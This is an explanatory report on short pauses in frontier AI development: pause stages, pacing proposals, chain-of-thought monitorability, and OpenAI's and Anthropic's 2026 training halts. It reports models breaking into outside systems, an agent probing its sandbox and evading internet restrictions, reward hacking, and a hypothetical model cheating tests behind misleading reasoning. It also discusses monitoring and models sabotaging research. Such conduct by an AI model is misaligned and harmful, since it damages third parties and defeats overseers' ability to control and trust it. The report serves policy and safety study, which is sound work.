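# Pausing frontier AI training for a limited period: feasibility, cost to developers, and the link with transparency requirements

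## What a limited pause stops, and what readable reasoning means

In a limited pause in AI development, a company stops some stage of its work on new models for days to months, intending to resume. The companies relevant here are frontier developers, the few firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two questions are whether such a company would stop for a few months to do safety work, and whether that is the best thing to ask of it. Until 2026, there was little evidence beyond promises and refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made several short pauses, which provide some evidence of what companies do in practice.

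Safety work includes alignment, security, testing and monitoring. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers intend. The most important security task is preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model operates. Many people who want companies to make time for this work also want transparency, meaning that models reason in text people can read and companies let outsiders check their conduct. Both demands burden the developer, and a company with rivals close behind may resist taking on both.

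### The stages of building a model

What a pause means depends on which stage of development it applies to. Researchers start work on a new model by training many small models and running short tests to find better methods, such as a cleaner way of filtering data or a more efficient network design. Each test uses a tiny share of the company's computing power, and the methods that work are used in the next large model.

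The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage in building a large language model. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer then gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. A developer can release several stronger models from the same base model by running several rounds of RL, without pretraining again.

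Staff usually get the finished model before customers do, and use it to write code and run experiments, including some for its successor. Release outside the company comes last, often to selected partners before the general public.

| Stage paused | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | The search for better training methods | Large training runs that use known methods; all products |
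| Pretraining | Work on the next base model | Small experiments; RL on existing base models; internal use; sales |
| Reinforcement learning | Gains in skill from practice on tasks | Small experiments; pretraining; sales of existing models |
| Internal use | The new model's help in building its successor | Research by people and older models |
| Outside release | Customers' access to the new model, and the income from it | All training, and internal use |

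Holding back a new model's release protects the public from its misuse, but unless the developer also restricts internal use, its staff can immediately use the model to help develop the next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a hold on release alongside delays to Anthropic's internal launches.

A pause can also apply to internal use. During a waiting period after training, a developer may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of 14 days, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Anthropic's version exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects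 that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The distinction is blurry, because a better method for finding errors in a model's code could serve both exempt and forbidden work.

Pretraining attracts the most attention because it is big and has a start date. It is also the stage where a pause leaves the most research running. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in late 2026, smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. It is therefore useful to distinguish the length of a pause from its effective delay, which is how much later a given capability arrives because of the pause. For example, researchers who spend a six-week pause finding a faster training method may finish the postponed run nearly on time.

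Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, emphasizes this gap. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) judges that pausing one pretraining run for six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities less than a 14-day waiting period would, if the company kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up its own development. The estimate comes from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the direction is plausible because the waiting period would recur with each new AI model, while the pretraining pause would happen only once.

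### Pause, delay and pacing

The word "pause" can easily mislead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage to the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which changed "delayed" to "paused".

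The two positions are compatible, because Amodei rejects a stop to development as a whole but held back only one stage at one company. Since Anthropic intends to resume, the hold counts as a limited pause of pretraining, even if he prefers another term.

A delay is harder to measure than a halt to a run already in progress, because its length depends on when the run would otherwise have begun. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, but accepts that the date probably moved. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

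Pacing means slowing development by rules or limits without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and added that "progress will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that pacing in his sense does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

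A pacing rule can still force a pause. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above a measured capability threshold until specified safeguards exist. A developer that reached the threshold without the safeguards would have to stop until they were ready. Lifland would rather pace development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow every stage before release and would not require judging whether a particular model is safe enough.

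Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called "pacing" the blander term that the frontier companies had settled on, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training and some releases, but neither was stopping. The suspicion is fair, because "pacing" commits a company to very little until someone attaches a number to it.

Amodei's rejection of a pause is also ambiguous about who would take part. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely (he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the first reason as an objection to an American pause that China does not join. On that reading, only the other two reasons would count against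 a pause that all relevant parties joined, and Amodei has yet to say whether he would want one.

The worry about rivals is that a pause would shrink a developer's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability level. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer with a three-month lead loses six weeks while its nearest rival keeps going, its lead shrinks by roughly half. If the effective delay is only a week, the developer loses far less of its lead, but new capabilities also arrive only a week later. A developer therefore cannot easily claim both that its pause was a large sacrifice and that its research carried on almost as before.

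### The request of March 2023

The best-known demand for a limited pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

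The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and wanted research redirected towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, confirmed that the request would not affect other research or products already on the market. However, it refers to models *larger* than GPT-4, while the letter refers to *more powerful* ones. A developer knows a model's size before training begins but learns how powerful it is only by testing it. RL can also make a model more powerful without making it larger, so a limit on size alone would still allow a method that developers have used far more heavily since 2023.

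During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, liability rules and public funding for safety research. Six months looks short for this work, even as a minimum.

No major developer complied. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Max Tegmark, the Institute co-founder who organised the letter, said that executives had not paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. His explanation fits the request, which depended on every key actor pausing together and gave no company a reason to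 go first.

Anthropic's delay of 2026 differs on almost every point. One company chose it, set the dates, and decides when the safety work is good enough to resume. It therefore needed no one else's agreement, but whether this kind of delay is the right goal remains an open question. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with the extra time spent on serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Lifland goes further and asks for a pause of all AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

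These requests reflect a disagreement about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. A single pause of weeks or months is shorter than either, so the case for one has to rest on particular tasks that can be done in that time, or on its value as practice for a longer pause.

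### Two kinds of transparency

The second demand on developers, transparency, also has two parts. The first is transparency about the company, which means disclosure and outside access. Amodei wants the law to require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. He also wants embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he offered them desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with staff at Anthropic, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

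Infobae correctly adds that being watched is different from slowing down, though evaluators of this kind could at least confirm that a slowdown had happened. According to thezvi, the companies have in practice let evaluators in but withheld some of the access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

Transparency about the model concerns its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer. For example, a model planning a delivery route may list the stops, try one order, and switch to another because of a road closure before giving its answer. A person or a second AI system overseeing the model can read this text and look for signs of trouble. A company can have one kind of transparency without the other. It might publish every incident but run a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, or it might have a model with a readable chain of thought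 and not share that text with anyone outside the company.

A model's written reasoning may not stay readable. Training can push a model towards a private shorthand, and some experimental designs let a model pass strings of numbers between steps instead of writing words. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it builds them into training. If an advance makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow, a developer that rejects it incurs a safety tax, meaning the extra cost, lost performance or lost time that a safety measure imposes. A pause also imposes a safety tax, mostly in lost time. Researchers have begun to measure the safety tax of keeping reasoning readable.

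Readable text is of limited use if it misleads, so this section distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's relevant behaviour from what they can observe, chiefly the chain of thought.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails ten tests. The model writes in its chain of thought that the programmer is in a hurry, so it will skip the repair and make the program return the ten expected results, and then it does so. If the model actually cheated because RL had rewarded it for passing tests, and would have done the same without the hurry, its stated reason is false and its reasoning is unfaithful. Yet an overseer who reads the reasoning learns about the cheating before anyone relies on the program, which is what monitorability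 requires. Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, as when a model records the true cause of every step in a shorthand that no overseer can decode.

Faithfulness is harder to establish than monitorability, because nobody has an independent record of what produced the answer. A tester can remove the remark about the hurry, run the task again and see whether the model still cheats. If it does, the stated reason was probably not the real one. To test monitorability, the tester needs to know only what the model did and whether the overseer caught it. The result applies to a particular overseer and kind of misconduct, and is least informative about tasks so easy that the model can misbehave without writing anything first.

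## The pauses developers made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their model development more than once in 2026, usually after a model had acted outside the limits its developer had set. The halts varied widely in scope. In August, Anthropic suspended only its riskier training tasks. In September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and most internal use of its strongest models for 11 days.

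| Developer and period | What stopped | What carried on | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in RL | Testing and repair of existing tasks | Faulty tasks, and accidental training on chains of thought | About a month | A new review of every repaired task |
| OpenAI, July to August | RL on its latest models meant for release | Research that met new security controls | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Stronger training environments and wider monitoring |
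| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The same attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Unstated, probably under six weeks | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Other RL, and product releases | Claude models' break-ins during outside tests | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | A new monitoring system or a manual review |
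| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models | An agent's unauthorised internet access during training | 11 days | Further safeguards |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, and some releases | No incident; declared a precaution | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

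The developers decided on each halt and restart themselves. Neither company said it halted because a regulator ordered it to or restarted because an outsider consented.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the work involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. This first stop may have affected more of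 OpenAI's research than the two-week pause that later made the news, but OpenAI gave no dates for it.

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused internal access to a different model, a new one that could work on a task for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs. OpenAI wrote that the new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

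On 18 August, OpenAI announced the better-known pause, a two-week halt to RL on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. The pause had already ended, so it must have begun by about 4 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to the Hugging Face attack and adds that it covered some training of Astra, the company's next flagship model. The phrase "intended for deployment" leaves open whether OpenAI kept training research-only models.

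OpenAI then found a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

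Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI held it back because of what it might be able to do, which is how a capability threshold is supposed to work. However, OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra had yet to move to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

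OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about model behaviour before the large run started. On 28 August, with new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI allowed the large run to proceed but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

The length of this hold is uncertain because OpenAI's statements do not make clear when it began. If it began when OpenAI acknowledged the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks, but the run may not have been due to start until sometime in August. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August, then wrote in September that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused.

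The large run was for future versions of Astra, so Astra's own launch did not depend on it. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For customers, the summer's pauses therefore delayed the launch by some weeks at most.

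OpenAI also introduced a rule for much smaller pauses. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI wrote that the teams on call "are expected to pause the activity", which leaves the decision with people. The rule is still more specific than the conditions OpenAI published for ending its large pauses, because it has a defined trigger and a time limit.

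### Anthropic's pauses from spring to August

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said, only days before OpenAI's announcement, that a pause on its own models was not required. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed several pauses, some of them months old. The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic distinguished between pausing a model and pausing some of the tasks used to train it. Still, few people reading the first statement would have expected the company to disclose a partial halt in RL soon afterwards.

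The earliest interruption, in February, was very short. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without completing the assigned task. Staff returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and the rule for scoring the result. One reason for the pause was that Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its staff could check them. Another was that it had accidentally trained on chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

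The freeze stopped the supply of new and altered tasks, but Anthropic did not report stopping all training. Each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review process before it could enter another training run. The freeze therefore had a clearer end condition than most of the year's other pauses, because staff could check environments one at a time and return each to use when it passed.

Anthropic also paused product work that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

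The August halts followed publicly reported incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In both cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so evaluators could measure their full abilities.

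Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. For several weeks, it also stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation were running again and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated version of the new monitoring system.

The RL pause matters more than the evaluation pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, ranks them this way because the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive. A further reason is that a developer that pauses evaluations but continues training knows less about what its model can do while the model is still improving.

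Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time. The LessWrong commentator suspected that this model had finished training a while earlier and had spent the weeks since then in pre-release checks. If so, the RL pause affected later models, and the release of Fable 5.1 is not evidence that the pause was fake.

### OpenAI's 11-day halt

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This pause was much broader than the one in August, which covered RL on models meant for deployment. According to IANS, OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

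Reports differ on the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which reproduces agency copy, gives 2 September, while OpenAI's September incident report gives 20 September. A later OpenAI statement quoted by The Tribune supports the second date. It says that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. The earlier date is probably a copying error that dropped a zero. If it were correct, OpenAI would have waited nearly three weeks after the incident before pausing.

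OpenAI restarted RL training and "internal inference" (running models inside the company) after security tests, repairs and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems. Customers apparently kept access to released models throughout, since the paused inference was described as "internal". The company had said it would resume only once it had further safeguards in place, but it alone judged whether they were good enough.

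The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

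### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, Amodei explains in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. He says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

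The delay is stated as "at least six weeks", but without exact dates, a move from November to January could mean up to about three months. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei as also promising to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This commits Anthropic to more than a fixed break would, because the delay does not end automatically on a set date, but the promise includes no measurable standard for progress.

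Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and some product launches. On 9 November, it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Customers therefore received new models in the month Anthropic had planned to begin the postponed run.

OpenAI did not announce a matching delay when Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November. Its chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman published their own essay that day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a proposal for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These proposals are for the whole industry, and OpenAI could support them without stopping any of its own work.

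### Releases held back

The longest publicly recorded pause of the year delayed a release. According to Amodei, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available only in June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. In the meantime, a small group of partners could use them for cyber defence. In April, thezvi's *Claude Mythos* called Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public.

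Four months probably overstates the length of this hold. Anthropic was still running RL on Mythos Preview at some point in February, when it discarded the three days of training. Any developer would then have needed time to finish and test the model before selling it. The date on which Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos is not public.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release for an unstated number of weeks in the summer. It launched the model in September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company cited the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's 11-day training halt was still in force that day, so the company was briefly holding back both the training of its strongest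 models and the release of one it had already built.

In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had also postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

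### Google and Meta

Google and Meta had incidents similar to those at their rivals. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities, which Google disclosed on 18 September after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test by an outside security firm, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. KTVU's chronology includes OpenAI's halted rollout but no halt in training at Google or Meta.

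Meta was still launching models in early September. In the week of Astra's launch, Simon Willison quoted an assessment that ranked Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 above Astra on a general index of model ability. Frontier development therefore continued during the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, even in the few weeks when both were holding back some RL.

Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours of its publication, but Nolan mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta.

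### Triggers, lengths and end conditions

Four of the six halts in the table came after models broke into outside systems or reached the internet without permission. The April freeze came after Anthropic found defects in its own training, and before any of these incidents became public. Only Anthropic's November delay did not follow a particular failure. After the August pauses, Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". The November delay is the closest any developer has come to pausing proactively, although Anthropic had repeatedly found weaknesses in its own safeguards that summer.

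These pauses are therefore stronger evidence that companies will stop after a visible failure than that they will stop before one happens. After a break-in, a company has a specific fault to repair, outsiders are asking questions, and continuing unchanged may be hard to defend even to its own staff. Before any failure, a company has none of these reasons to pause. The one example of a pause before a failure comes from a company whose leaders have long called for caution, so it is weak evidence of how other companies would behave.

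No training halt is known to have reached three months. The broadest, in September, was shorter than all the others except Anthropic's three-day rollback. The longest planned halt applies to a single pretraining run and lets other research continue. Six cases are too few to establish that broader halts are shorter, but it would be a plausible pattern, since a broad halt keeps more researchers and computers from their usual work and so gives a company more reason to end it quickly. A proposal for a pause of several months should therefore specify which stages would stop, because a company's willingness to postpone one run for six weeks does not show that it would halt all training for that long.

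The public often learned of these decisions late. Anthropic disclosed its April freeze at the end of August, and OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay to investors in its October prospectus, but Amodei did not explain it publicly until the end of November. Developers may have made other pauses, particularly short ones, that they have not disclosed.

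The conditions for resuming were mostly general, and the companies wrote many of them during the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argued in August that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. This is sensible, since a pause that ends on a set date may end before the work is done, but it depends on the standards being high enough. The August restart is a partial test of whether they were. OpenAI let its largest RL run proceed on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, an agent in one of its training runs got past the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI had to stop again.

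## How far a pause of weeks or months delays new capabilities

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much later new capabilities arrive. OpenAI's broad September halt lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's narrower hold on pretraining will last at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a hold like Anthropic's delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, OpenAI's halt caused a longer delay than Anthropic's hold will, provided it was more than about a quarter as effective as a complete stop.

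### Why progress continues during a pause

A developer that starts a pretraining run late can recover some of the lost time if its methods and hardware improve during the wait. Suppose a 100-day run starts 42 days late, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, and the developer's stock of chips doubles every year. Six more weeks of experiments then reduce the computing power needed by about 8%, and the developer has about 8% more chips when the run begins. The run now takes about 85 days, so the base model arrives 27 days late instead of 42. These rates are round numbers for illustration, and faster progress in methods or hardware would shrink the delay further.

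Developers can also gain new capabilities without a new base model. While a training run is postponed, the developer can use the chips reserved for it to run more experiments or do more RL on an existing base model, and may get a stronger model before the postponed one exists. The effective delay could be a few days if RL and better methods are producing most of the gains, or several weeks if further RL yields little and progress depends on the next base model.

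A broader pause closes these routes. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) describes a temporary halt in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money from existing models but could not train new frontier models. Some progress would continue, because engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data early and save it for later. The efficiency gains would also reduce the computing power needed for later reinforcement learning, which requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks. Still, the effective delay should be close to the length of the halt.

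A common measure of capability is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A complete six-week stop would leave it about 21% below where it would have been, so a model that would have handled 20-hour tasks would handle tasks of just under 16 hours. If the pause delayed progress by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its nominal length, the model would handle tasks of about 19.7 hours, a difference probably too small for current tests to detect.

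A company could still use a six-week pause for valuable work on alignment or security, even if new capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But people outside the company, such as those defending hospitals or banks against AI-assisted hacking, would get almost no extra time to prepare.

### The overhang argument

Some people object to pausing because developers could catch up quickly afterward. They worry that unused hardware and ideas would build up during a pause and that capabilities would jump when training resumed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, especially by using more computing power for training. A jump would be dangerous because developers would have less time to test models at each level of capability and learn from failures before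 reaching the next.

Some people conclude that it is safer not to slow down at all. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this view among common objections, on the grounds that faster work on capabilities might make progress smoother, and smoothness might matter more than having longer to prepare. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives the view some support. In this deliberately simple model, a pause that mainly slows software enlarges the overhang and raises the maximum speed of the later takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up their own development and capabilities rise very fast. However, the model also counts against racing ahead, because bringing advanced AI forward through extra investment is likely to make takeoff faster too.

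According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. Someone must suddenly lift or evade the restriction, and progress must be able to return most of the way to where it would have been without the restriction. A government could avoid the first condition by raising the limit in steps. The more that research has to happen in sequence, the less progress can catch up, because extra chips cannot immediately supply the results of experiments that nobody has run.

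Developers can accumulate few extra chips during a pause of weeks. If a developer's stock of chips doubles every year, six weeks adds about 8%, whereas ten years would multiply it roughly a thousandfold. Proposals for long pauses therefore have to address hardware. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain one such proposal, which they co-authored, in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. It would stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Data centres could then keep expanding without adding to the hardware available for a sudden training run.

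The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about "dry tinder", meaning computing power that builds up under an international agreement and could allow a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less important for a slowdown within the United States, which it thinks could gain a year or so at most.

Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a pause of weeks. Even if a developer caught up completely on the day it resumed training after a six-week pause, the jump would equal six weeks of ordinary progress, or about 27% in task length at the doubling rate above. A complete catch-up would also mean that the pause had caused no lasting delay. Critics and supporters should both expect a short pause to have less effect than the word "pause" suggests.

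A pause is hard to time because extra time would reduce the danger most during a critical window, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and resuming before the window opens may leave no more time inside it, and possibly less. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. The AI Futures Project is more favourable to acting early. It expects an early slowdown to lengthen both the period before takeoff and, to a lesser extent, takeoff itself, and adds that companies and governments would learn how to slow down competently.

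### What a waiting period does

A waiting period is meant to slow takeoff itself by making staff keep using older models for capabilities research until the period ends. Amodei wants such a rule to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests letting a government agency extend the initial 60 to 90 days substantially.

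The delay depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes research 10% faster, a company that waits 14 days to use it, as in Anthropic's trial, loses little more than a day of progress. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company works at half its possible speed for two weeks and loses a week. Four successive models like this would delay it by four weeks. A waiting period therefore delays progress only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, but much more once AI does most of the research.

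Lifland measures the delay to two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that performs at the level of the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research and development. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland's median estimate is that a 14-day waiting period, if a company kept it throughout takeoff, would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. For a period of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for SAR and about 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI.

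On these figures, a waiting period delays SAR by roughly its own length and TED-AI by nearly twice its length, while a pretraining pause causes an effective delay of about one-twentieth of its length. This difference is large enough to matter even if the exact numbers are wrong. However, the benefit of a waiting period depends on the company keeping to it. A company that tried a 14-day wait with one or two models and then dropped it would probably lose only a few days.

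The AI Futures Project also argues for waiting periods on grounds other than delay. In August it suggested that companies use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research. The public would then probably get a new model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would give society more warning. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or align its successor with its own goals. A shorter waiting period would have smaller benefits of the same kinds.

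### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up AI research. In its standard form, the simulation multiplies the computing power a developer has accumulated in training by the efficiency of its software, or the capability gained per unit of computation. Software improves through research effort, which combines experiments with the work of people and AI systems, and improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers to estimate a crucial input, how strongly software progress responds to computing power for experiments. In the simulation, experiments are the main bottleneck during takeoff.

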